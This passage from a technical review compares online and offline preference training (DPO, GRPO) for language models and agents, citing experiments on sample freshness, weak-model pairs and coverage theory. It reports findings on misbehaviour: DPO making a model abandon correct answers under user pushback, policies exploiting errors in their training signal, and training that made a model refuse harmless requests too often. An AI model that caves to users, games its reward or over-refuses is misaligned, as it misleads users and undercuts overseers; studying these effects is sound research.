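Group-relative training has the same coarse label, since each trajectory's advantage applies to all its actions. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Salesforce Koa*, who trained a 120-billion-parameter model for customer-service and sales work, make exceptions for certain errors. The loss covers only the assistant's tokens, averaged within each trajectory and then across trajectories, so a long conversation has no more weight than a short one. The exceptions are these:

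- If a message contains a malformed tool call or broken thinking tags, its tokens get a fixed negative advantage, whatever the outcome of the task.
- If a trajectory exceeds the length limit, the mask removes it from the update.
- If the agent makes the same call twice in a row, the whole trajectory gets a reward of 0.

Suppose a five-message trajectory solves the task better than the others in its group, but its third message contains a broken call. The rule makes the third message less probable and the other four more probable. A format reward of the kind described earlier would lower the score of the whole trajectory, which would also penalize the four good messages. The rule also works when every trajectory in a group is equally successful, provided the program keeps the group, but Koa's program discards groups with equal rewards.

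Masking over-long trajectories, as Zhao and colleagues did with unfinished puzzle answers, does not train the model to stop rambling. The duplicate rule is the harshest of the three because it cancels credit for everything the agent achieved. As written, it applies even if the second call was a sensible retry after an error.

The model's success rate on a benchmark of 97 simulated business tasks rose from 79% to 87%. Chen and colleagues did not test the three rules separately, so the gain can only be attributed to the recipe as a whole.

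### Whether agents need fresh rollouts at every step

Fresh samples take longer to generate for an agent than for a chatbot because every rollout has to wait for its tools, and they can cost more because some tools charge fees. Zhou and colleagues found that 50 updates of GRPO for their research agent cost about $350 in search fees, with 128 tasks per update and eight rollouts per task. Each update took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 graphics processors, so all 50 took roughly a day. Bursts of calls also risked hitting the search provider's rate limits.

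They put the search cost of their offline training at zero, but this leaves out the searches needed to make the data. Four pairs per task require at least four trajectories, so 21,000 pairs require at least 21,000 trajectories. To estimate other systems' costs, they assume 15 searches per trajectory and $1 per thousand searches. At those rates, 21,000 trajectories would cost about $315. The advantage of offline training is that a developer pays for the searches once, can spread them over time, and can reuse the pairs in any number of training runs.

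Old data also lose relevance faster when there are many turns. If the updated policy would repeat the old policy's action 95% of the time at each turn, it would follow an entire 15-turn trajectory only 46% of the time. At 90% agreement, this falls to 21%. After the first different action, the updated policy receives observations that the old data may not contain.

Zhou and colleagues collected scores from other reports for models before and after online training. Some scores rose and others fell. WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, far more than the 2.4 points OffSeeker gained from offline DPO. DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1 on the same benchmark but rose from 35.0 to 38.0 on XBench-DeepSearch. Online training can evidently produce large gains with a strong model and a large budget, but it does not do so reliably.

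Collecting data in rounds may capture much of the benefit. In the logic experiments of Jiao and colleagues, a second round of DPO with step ratings reached 57.3%, matching GRPO and slightly exceeding PPO's 56.2%. Those trajectories involved no outside tools. None of these agent studies varies only the age of the samples, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for maths and chat, so it is still unknown how often samples should be refreshed for agents.

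The difficulty of collecting fresh rollouts also depends on the environment. Koa's training used no real customers, and in most of its environments a frozen 30-billion-parameter model played the customer, produced the tool results and judged the outcome. Rollouts then require only computation, though the agent may learn the simulator's quirks. With an environment like this, or a test suite that runs in seconds, there is little reason to train on old trajectories. With slow or paid tools, a sensible start is to sample one large batch of the model's own trajectories, run a round of DPO, and repeat with a second batch from the updated model. If the second round still brings a clear gain, more frequent sampling is probably worthwhile.

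## Experiments comparing own samples with fixed preference pairs

Experiments can test whether to sample from the model during training, and how often. In a fair comparison, the run that samples new responses and the run that uses stored pairs start from the same model, use the same prompts, take their labels from the same judge and minimise the same loss. They also have the same computing budget, since repeatedly generating and scoring new responses can take far more computation than training on stored pairs.

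Comparing fixed pairs with fresh samples isolates the effect of the text's age only if the starting model wrote the fixed pairs. If other models wrote them, the author of the text differs too.

None of the studies below meets all five conditions, but each uses the same starting model, prompts and basic loss throughout its main comparison. This section introduces two of them. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) compares online with offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares different sources of fixed pairs.

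| Study | What differs between runs | Judge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Age of the sampler | Same | Same number of updates on chat prompts |
| *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* | Who wrote the responses | Same | Same prompts; own samples need extra generation |
| Kalisz and colleagues | Age of the sampler and the reference model | Same | Same number of judge calls |
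| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Which other models wrote the responses | Different | Weak pairs need about 6% of the generation compute |
| Curci and colleagues | Which other models wrote the responses | Different | Same number of updates |

### Early evidence

The first results, from 2024, favoured fresh samples. Guo and colleagues compared their online method with offline training on public preference data, using DPO, IPO and a third pairwise loss. Human raters preferred the online version in about two thirds of comparisons. Other models had written the responses in the public data, so the experiment could not separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of their age.

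Tajwar and colleagues tested a wider range of losses on toy problems and language models. Like Tang and colleagues, they found that sampling from the current policy generally helped. It helped most when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses.

### Fresh and old samples from the same model

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether fresh samples help. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote all the responses used in the offline runs. The experiment therefore measures the value of updating the sampler during training, but developers can't use it to decide whether to train on another model's pairs.

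The table gives the percentage of maths problems solved, averaged over 50 solutions per problem. Math500 and AMC23 are competition-style tests, and NuminaMath is a held-out part of the training collection.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
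| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500 and online DPO gained 11.3, so training on old samples gave more than half of the improvement. The four methods with fresher samples are within 1.7 points of one another, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3, which is too close to rank them. Even using a sampler up to 100 updates old caused no measurable loss. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so they add little evidence.

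Some of the five-point advantage may come from a looser penalty rather than fresher samples, because only the online and semi-online runs replaced the reference model.

Every run on chat prompts kept the reference fixed, and the advantage was much larger. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard.

| Training | AlpacaEval, older GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, older GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
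|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO in all four columns, by 12 to 30 points. The size of the gains depends heavily on the judge. Offline DPO added 26 points on AlpacaEval with the older GPT-4 as judge, but only 7 with GPT-4o. Semi-online training was less dependable here than on maths. An interval of 100 updates made training too unstable to use, and an interval of 10 beat offline DPO by less than 5 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge.

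High chat scores did not mean a better model overall. After online DPO on chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 43.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training. It still trailed the larger model on Arena-Hard, 50.4 to 56.4, and its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0.

Mixing the two kinds of prompt in one online run avoided most of the loss, with 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Training on chat first and then maths gave 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval, while the reverse order gave 33.3 and 78.8. A developer who trains in stages may therefore lose maths performance by ending on chat. There were no offline versions of these runs, so fixed pairs might cause the same forgetting.

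### When other models' pairs work better

All these results come from one model, which Meta had already trained on preferences. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tests five models, most of them much weaker, and finds that the better source of pairs depends on the model.

The fixed pairs used UltraFeedback responses written by a variety of models. For the own-sample pairs, the current model answered the same prompts at the start of each round. A small ranking model, PairRM, labelled both sets. Each model then went through two rounds of DPO in every possible order. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

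| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
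| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own samples and 3.1 from the fixed pairs. Zephyr, a fine-tuned model with no earlier preference training, gained 5.6 from its own samples and 12.7 from the fixed pairs. Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own samples and barely changed with the fixed pairs.

The study explains the pattern with two stages of training. In the first, which it calls preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes a good response, so varied examples help most. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes good responses some of the time, and high-quality pairs help more. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Zephyr moved into it after one round on fixed pairs, and the other three models stayed in the first.

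To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of which model wrote the responses, the researchers made a third set of pairs for Zephyr from responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better than the UltraFeedback ones but less varied. The table gives Zephyr's gains in points.

| Who wrote the responses | First round | Second round, after fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Various models (UltraFeedback) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
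| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The reversal between rounds fits the two-stage account, but the Llama pairs differ from the UltraFeedback pairs in both quality and variety, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of quality and variety. In the second round, Zephyr's own samples did better than the Llama pairs only after the correction for length. Without the correction, the win rates were 36.9% for Zephyr's own samples and 37.0% for the Llama pairs.

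### A test for choosing the source

The study also gives a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, take the two responses in the model's own pair and the two in the fixed pair, and have the judge compare each of the first two with each of the others. If the model's own responses win more than half of all these comparisons, train on own samples. Otherwise, use the fixed pairs. (The caption of one of the study's tables has the ratio upside down, but the algorithm and the results fit only this reading.)

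Before training, Llama-3's own responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40%, Qwen's 35%, Phi-2's 23% and Pythia's 22%. Across the five models, with three starting points each, the test selected the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though in four of those the sources differed by less than a point. It failed for Zephyr after a round on its own samples. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of comparisons, so the test selected own samples, but these added 5.5 points and fixed pairs added 8.5. The test also always selects one of the two sources, although using neither would have been better in Pythia's first round.

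In effect, the test picks the source with the better responses. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that a model trained with DPO learns mostly from the chosen response. But response quality cannot be the only factor, because pairs made from Llama-3's responses helped Zephyr no more than pairs made from its own, even though Llama-3's responses were surely better than Zephyr's at the start.

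The test helps explain why fixed pairs followed by own samples suited Zephyr. At the start, even the better of two Zephyr responses was often poor, so there was little worth reinforcing. Two rounds on its own samples raised its win rate from 8.1% to only 19.2%, while one round on fixed pairs raised it to 20.8%. After that round, its new responses won 66% of comparisons with the fixed ones, so a second round on fixed pairs would have shown it mostly responses worse than its own.

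Training on fixed pairs first and then on the model's own samples can lower the score with some losses. With SLiC-HF, another pairwise loss, Llama-3 reached 28.9% on fixed pairs, then fell to 12.7% when it trained on its own samples. With DPO, it reached 40.6% after training in the same order.

These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh sampling most useful when good responses were rare. The number of refreshes may explain the difference. In the two-round experiments, a model wrote one batch of responses at the start of each round and trained on it for the rest of the round. A model that samples new responses every few updates could gradually learn to write responses that the starting model almost never writes, provided that early updates produce small improvements that later updates can build on.

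### Learning from pairs of weak models

Fixed pairs can help a model that has not had preference training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that the chosen response in these pairs need not be better than what the model already writes, as long as it is clearly better than the rejected one.

In a toy experiment, DPO learned the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected answers and moved the model far beyond any example in the data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

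The main experiment replaced Tülu 3's preference data. The original data contained responses from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, which were scored by GPT-4o. The new data paired responses from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with the larger model's response always labeled as preferred. Both datasets used the same prompts, and both training runs started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks.

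| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself scored 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to improve. In further tests with 21 combinations of Qwen models, gains grew with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairs that preferred a 72-billion-parameter model's response to one from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse. In those runs the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, so training may have pushed the model away from text that was better than its own.

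The benefit of weak pairs also seems to depend on a model's earlier training. Training on UltraFeedback pairs from models weaker than Llama 3 raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.6 points, while the fine-tuned Tülu model gained 6.2 points from its best weak pairs. The benchmarks differ slightly, but the contrast fits the two-stage account, because only the Llama model had already had preference training.

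In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score rose by 0.4 points, while fine-tuning on the same responses lowered it by 1.2. Preference training on its own text can therefore improve a model slightly without a judge. But the model wrote each response only once, so there was no choosing among samples, and the study has no run with fresh, judged samples for comparison. Matching the Tülu 3 data is a strong result for fixed pairs that are so easy to produce, but it does not show that they work as well as online training.

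### Olmo 3 and the side effects of fixed generators

The *Olmo 3* team adopted the method on a large scale. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs came from 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. Curci and colleagues note that the Olmo team found the first two kinds complementary, with neither strictly better. Reinforcement learning followed, as in the length-control experiment.

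Using one strong and one weak model for every pair has a drawback, because anything that distinguishes the two can serve as a clue to the label. Curci and colleagues work out how good a clue it is. Suppose a share p_c of the chosen model's responses have some feature, such as bullet points, and a share p_r of the rejected model's do. If the two models write independently, the feature alone identifies the chosen response with probability

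½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

With shares of 80% and 30%, it succeeds 75% of the time. More data does not weaken the clue, because every pair comes from the same two models.

Length and formatting were strong clues to which response was chosen. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. On school maths problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting, not length, perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models.

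Curci and colleagues then trained six small open models on the prompts of an existing Olmo 2 preference dataset. Training on the original responses, which came from many models and were judged by a language model, improved average scores for all six by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Training on responses from the two Qwen3 models changed scores by between −3.0 and +1.6 points, and did worse than the original data in every case. Responses from nine generators, ranked by the generators' benchmark scores instead of by a judge, improved three of the four models tested, but scores stayed below those from the judged data. The team did not remove the formatting clues from the data directly, so the evidence that they caused the poor results is indirect.

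Curci and colleagues found no average gain on the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, which is hard to reconcile with the success that *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reported on the 7-billion-parameter version. The studies differ in model size, generators, loss and learning rates, any of which could affect the result. Developers would do well to test weak pairs on their own model before relying on them.

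Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 forms of objection, some forceful. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% after fine-tuning to 32% after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not lower it. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone caused less than half of the rise from 12% to 32%.

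Almost nothing in the preference data resembles a model giving up a right answer when a user disputes it. Only 4% of the examples have several turns. The user corrects a fact in just 11, and the model doesn't give up a right answer in any of them. However, Qwen3-32B gives up right answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Reversing the preference labels lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the generators' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

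When the trained model writes both responses, the label cannot be predicted from differences between generators. The two shares in the formula start out equal, and only the judge's choices can make them differ. Training on own samples should therefore avoid this side effect, though a judge that favours agreement or bullet points would reintroduce it. Neither study tested this.

### Self-generated and human-written refusals

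In safety training, who should write the chosen response is a practical question, because human-written refusals are easy to collect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two ways of building safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. In one, the chosen response was a human-written refusal and the rejected response was the fine-tuned model's own answer. In the other, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to refuse, and its own refusal became the chosen response.

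The researchers chose to train the model on its own refusals instead of human-written ones. The model gave the human-written refusals a low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training towards its own refusals did not have these effects. The chosen text in both cases existed before training, so the comparison tests the effect of who wrote it, not how recently it was written.

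The report gives no figures for either effect, and the refusals also differ in content. In response to a question about how to make a computer virus, the human-written refusal states only that it cannot answer this question for now, while the model's own refusal names the request. The human-written refusal would fit any question, so a model that learns to produce it could easily start refusing harmless ones. A test with specific human-written refusals would show whether authorship itself matters. Until then, using the model's own refusals is an easy precaution, since a single system prompt is enough to collect them.

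### What each approach costs

| Source of pairs | Sampling | Judging | Memory during training | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | None | None | Lowest | None |
| Own samples, collected once | One batch | Once, for any number of runs | Lowest | Before training only |
| Semi-online | New batch every s updates | New for every run | Sampler and judge also need memory | Short, if generation runs in parallel |
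| Fully online | Every update | New for every run | Sampler and judge also need memory | At every update |

Fully online training can require far more sampling than training on a fixed dataset. The chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues went through 1,000 prompts about 47 times in 1,500 updates. At eight responses per prompt, a fully online run of that length generates about 375,000 responses, compared with 8,000 for a dataset collected once. The hardware burden was moderate, with 8 graphics processors used for generation and 32 for training.

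The choice of loss also affects memory use. Online DPO trains on two responses per prompt, so it needs less memory than GRPO, which trains on the whole group. Offline DPO saves more because stored log-probabilities can replace the reference model, which must stay available when training on fresh samples.

Judging can cost more than sampling if the judge is a commercial model. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the GPT-4o labels for the 271,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000, or nearly 4 cents per prompt. At that rate, the 47 passes above would cost about $1,700. That is less than the fixed dataset's labels cost, but the developer would pay it again for every run, including failed ones. Using an open reward model or a verifier avoids the fee.

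Kalisz and colleagues gave offline and online DPO the same number of judge calls, which matters in biology because a single simulation can take days. Their model predicts the shape of a protein, and the score, between 0 and 1, measures how close the prediction is to the known structure. Offline DPO used all its calls on one batch from the starting model, while online DPO spread them over several rounds and reset the reference model at each round.

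With 100 calls, online and offline DPO scored almost the same. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average score of 0.71. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget, below the score of about 0.60 from keeping the best tenth of the untrained model's samples. These results favour spreading judgments over training when they are scarce but number in the hundreds, though results from a protein model may not carry over to language models.

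Online training was also faster. A run with 1,000 calls took about an hour and a half, compared with 22 hours offline, because the offline run trained on its fixed pairs until it converged, while the online run made a single pass over each new batch. Fixed pairs save time only if the developer also limits the number of passes over them. For agents, the choice of method may depend on the tools, as it did in the OffSeeker experiments because of search fees and rate limits.

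## Why training on own samples often does better

Part of the advantage of fresh samples is that each new judgment by a person, a verifier or a stronger model adds information that the stored pairs lack. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, for example, the online runs collected many more judgments than the offline runs.

The advantage is harder to explain when the judge is a reward model trained on the same stored pairs. All its information about human preferences comes from those pairs, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgments. According to the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any, so training directly on the pairs should work at least as well.

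In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues tested this closed case on text summaries with Pythia models. Their reward model was a copy of the starting policy with one extra layer that outputs a score, and they trained it on the same pairs as offline DPO. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Both methods used the same loss, settings and number of updates, yet the online model won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, more than a second pass over the original pairs did.

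Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and both optimisations reach their true optimum. This holds for any number of pairs, so an explanation of why one route does better in practice has to identify a condition that fails.

Using a model's own samples is not enough by itself to do better. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of self-play fine-tuning, which uses the policy's samples without a judge, has the same average update as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The samples' contribution averages to zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

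### Same loss, different samples

In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of possible explanations. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to relabel the pairs in four public datasets. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs. Online runs used the same pairs to train a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, which then evaluated fresh samples from the policy. Both used the IPO loss, and the larger preference model evaluated the results.

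A policy can score higher just because it has moved further from its starting point, so win rate was plotted against KL divergence from the starting policy. Both online and offline runs improved at first, then got worse as the policies began to exploit errors in their training signal. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though the offline runs were tuned over learning rates, values of β and training lengths while the online runs used one fixed configuration.

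To test whether online training does better because its responses are more varied, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order was little better than ordinary offline training, except on data from Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the good results of semi-online training. The same pairs evidently help more when the policy trains on them soon after generating them.

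Better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset from the final online policy, which wrote far better responses than the starting model, and had the large model label them. Training the starting policy offline on this dataset barely improved it. Pan and colleagues, however, gained a lot from improving the chosen responses. In Tang and colleagues' test, both responses in a pair came from the same policy, so they probably differed little, and neither resembled what the starting policy would write.

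The policies were also tested as classifiers, by checking which response in each pair had the higher implicit reward. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the stored pairs, while online policies stayed below about 50%, even though the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. Offline training made the policies better at telling responses apart without making them much better at writing. It also lowered the probability of the chosen responses more than online training did, so much of its accuracy came from lowering the probability of the rejected responses even further.

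The gap between online and offline training persists without a pairwise loss. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy only on the better of two responses, online training still did better than offline training on most datasets. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, policies trained on the shuffled data caught up with online training faster than those trained on ordinary offline data. Data variety therefore explains more of the gap for imitation losses and larger models than for a small model trained with IPO.

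Changing which responses were stored did help offline training, which worked best when the starting policy, or one close to it, had written at least one response in each pair. Pairs written by later policies did not work as well, even when the two responses differed greatly in quality.

### Coverage improves from round to round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a mathematical reason for sampling again after each update. Suppose judges like answers that include a worked example, and the ideal policy includes one in half of its answers. A pair provides information about this preference only if exactly one of its responses has an example.

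| Share of the sampler's answers with an example | Informative pairs | Coverage number C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 25 |
| 10% | 18% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 42% | 1.2 |
| 50% (ideal policy) | 50% | 1 |

With one feature, C is the feature's variance under the ideal policy divided by its variance under the sampler, so lower is better. With many features, C is the largest such ratio for any combination of them. An offline learner that starts at 1% gets 2% informative pairs throughout training, while an on-policy learner whose first update takes it from 1% to 10% gets nine times as many in its next batch.

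The theory covers policies of the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) )

where φ is a fixed list of features of the response and θ holds one learned weight per feature. Let r be the distance between the current weights and the ideal ones, and C(r) the worst coverage number of any policy within that distance. Kim and colleagues show that after a round of DPO on n fresh pairs, up to constants and logarithms,

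(new distance)² ≈ C(r) / n

A smaller distance gives a smaller C, which makes the next distance smaller still. For an offline learner, the numerator stays at C(R), where R is the greatest distance at which training might start. To bring the distance down to ε, the two need roughly this many pairs:

offline: C(R) / ε²

on-policy: the larger of C(R) · ln(R/ε) and R² / ε²

At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and ln(1/ε) is about 4.6. The paper's summary compares C/ε² with C · ln(1/ε), which suggests that offline training needs about 2,200 times as many pairs. That comparison leaves out the on-policy learner's R²/ε² term, which is often the larger one. With C(R) = 1,000 and R = 5, for example, the offline learner needs 10 million pairs and the on-policy learner about 250,000, a 40-fold difference.

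Both learners need about C(R) pairs before the guarantee implies any progress, because a judge has little to reward when the model rarely writes a good response. This may be why training on own samples helped the weakest models so little in the five-model comparison. The analysis also suggests using larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The ideal policy must have the form above, every batch must be large enough, and each round must find the exact minimum of the DPO loss. The labels must come from an exact oracle that follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. A reward model trained on stored pairs is not such an oracle, and a policy trained on its labels would converge to the reward model's preferences, including its errors. Coverage explains why fresh samples get a policy to the judge's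 optimum faster, but not why that optimum should be better than the result of training directly on the stored pairs.

The offline figure is also a worst case over starting policies. The theory does not explain Tang and colleagues' result with shuffled data either. The loss it assumes has a single minimum, so the order of the pairs should not matter, but it did in their experiment. Real networks stop well short of the minimum, so the path of training affects the final policy.

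Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid that removes the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they choose before training so that its responses vary in every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, with about d · R²/ε² pairs per round for d features. Finding that distribution requires a known list of features and a calculation for every prompt, which is far beyond what a developer can do with a language model.

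Their experiments instead test plain on-policy DPO. On summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model kept improving over five rounds of fresh samples, while five passes over the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. The same reward model evaluated both. On chat prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three passes of off-policy DPO gave 41.3%. The advantage thus appeared only after the sampler had been updated, as the theory predicts. However, the summary runs with fresh samples also received five times as many labels.

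### The separate preference model

Online DPO also differs from offline DPO because its judge is separate from the policy. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that this difference accounts for much of the performance gap. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue data relabelled by a larger reward model, which also judged the results. They trained a separate preference model, which they call explicit, from the same starting point and on the same pairs as the policy, but gave it a single output that scores a response.

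The explicit reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the offline DPO policy's implicit rewards did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels but the explicit model could not. A policy has many more ways to fit noise because it expresses a reward as a sum of log-probability ratios over many tokens.

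Their method, DP3O, passes the explicit model's estimates to the policy without any sampling. If p is the estimated probability that the chosen response wins, the loss replaces the label's certainty with a target:

target = α + (1 − α) · p

With p = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.85. The gradient is proportional to the difference between the target and the policy's estimate, so it is zero when the implicit-reward margin reaches log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The table gives average win rates against two baselines.

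| Method | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO and closed half of the gap. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which fits their results on the larger Mistral-7B better than it fits these results. Softening every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, and estimates from another DPO policy helped less than estimates from the explicit model. The benefit therefore came from what the explicit model had learned.

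The results depend heavily on the accuracy of that judge's labels. With 30% of labels flipped, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons, iterative DPO 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO still won 37.6%, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, because each round trained the policy further on the judge's mistakes.

Soft labels do not always help on fixed data. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiments, an off-policy method that learned from a reward model's probabilities reached 36.5%, while off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. The same method reached 44.0% with fresh samples.

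### Easier to judge than to write

Swamy and colleagues first rule out several explanations for why a separate reward model learns more from the same pairs. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed the win rate, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. The reward model's training data also does not have to be more varied. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy when the starting policy alone wrote all the pairs and GPT-4o labelled them.

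One explanation is that judging an output is easier than writing one. To judge a route through a maze, one only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one, a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones. A reward model can therefore find a simple rule that fits the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning or online DPO then looks for a policy that does well by that rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies that fit the pairs, including many that do not correspond to any simple rule.

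On this account, the two-stage method adds a preference for simple rewards. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the pairs contain but not how much of it a particular learner uses. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the second stage loses nothing, direct training would give the same result when restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction without first learning a reward.

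The paper's results with reward models fit this argument. A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a policy trained to express rewards through its log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference model made the policy's predictions even worse. The ranking was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as ones of equal size, and much larger ones did no better, so judging summaries does not seem to need much capacity.

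If this argument is right, training on a model's own samples should have less of an advantage when writing an answer is about as easy as judging it, as with answers of a word or two. The advantage should also shrink when the reward is as complicated as the best policy. It should be larger for long proofs, programs and research tasks, which are often much easier to check than to produce.

### When DPO and reward-based training share an optimum

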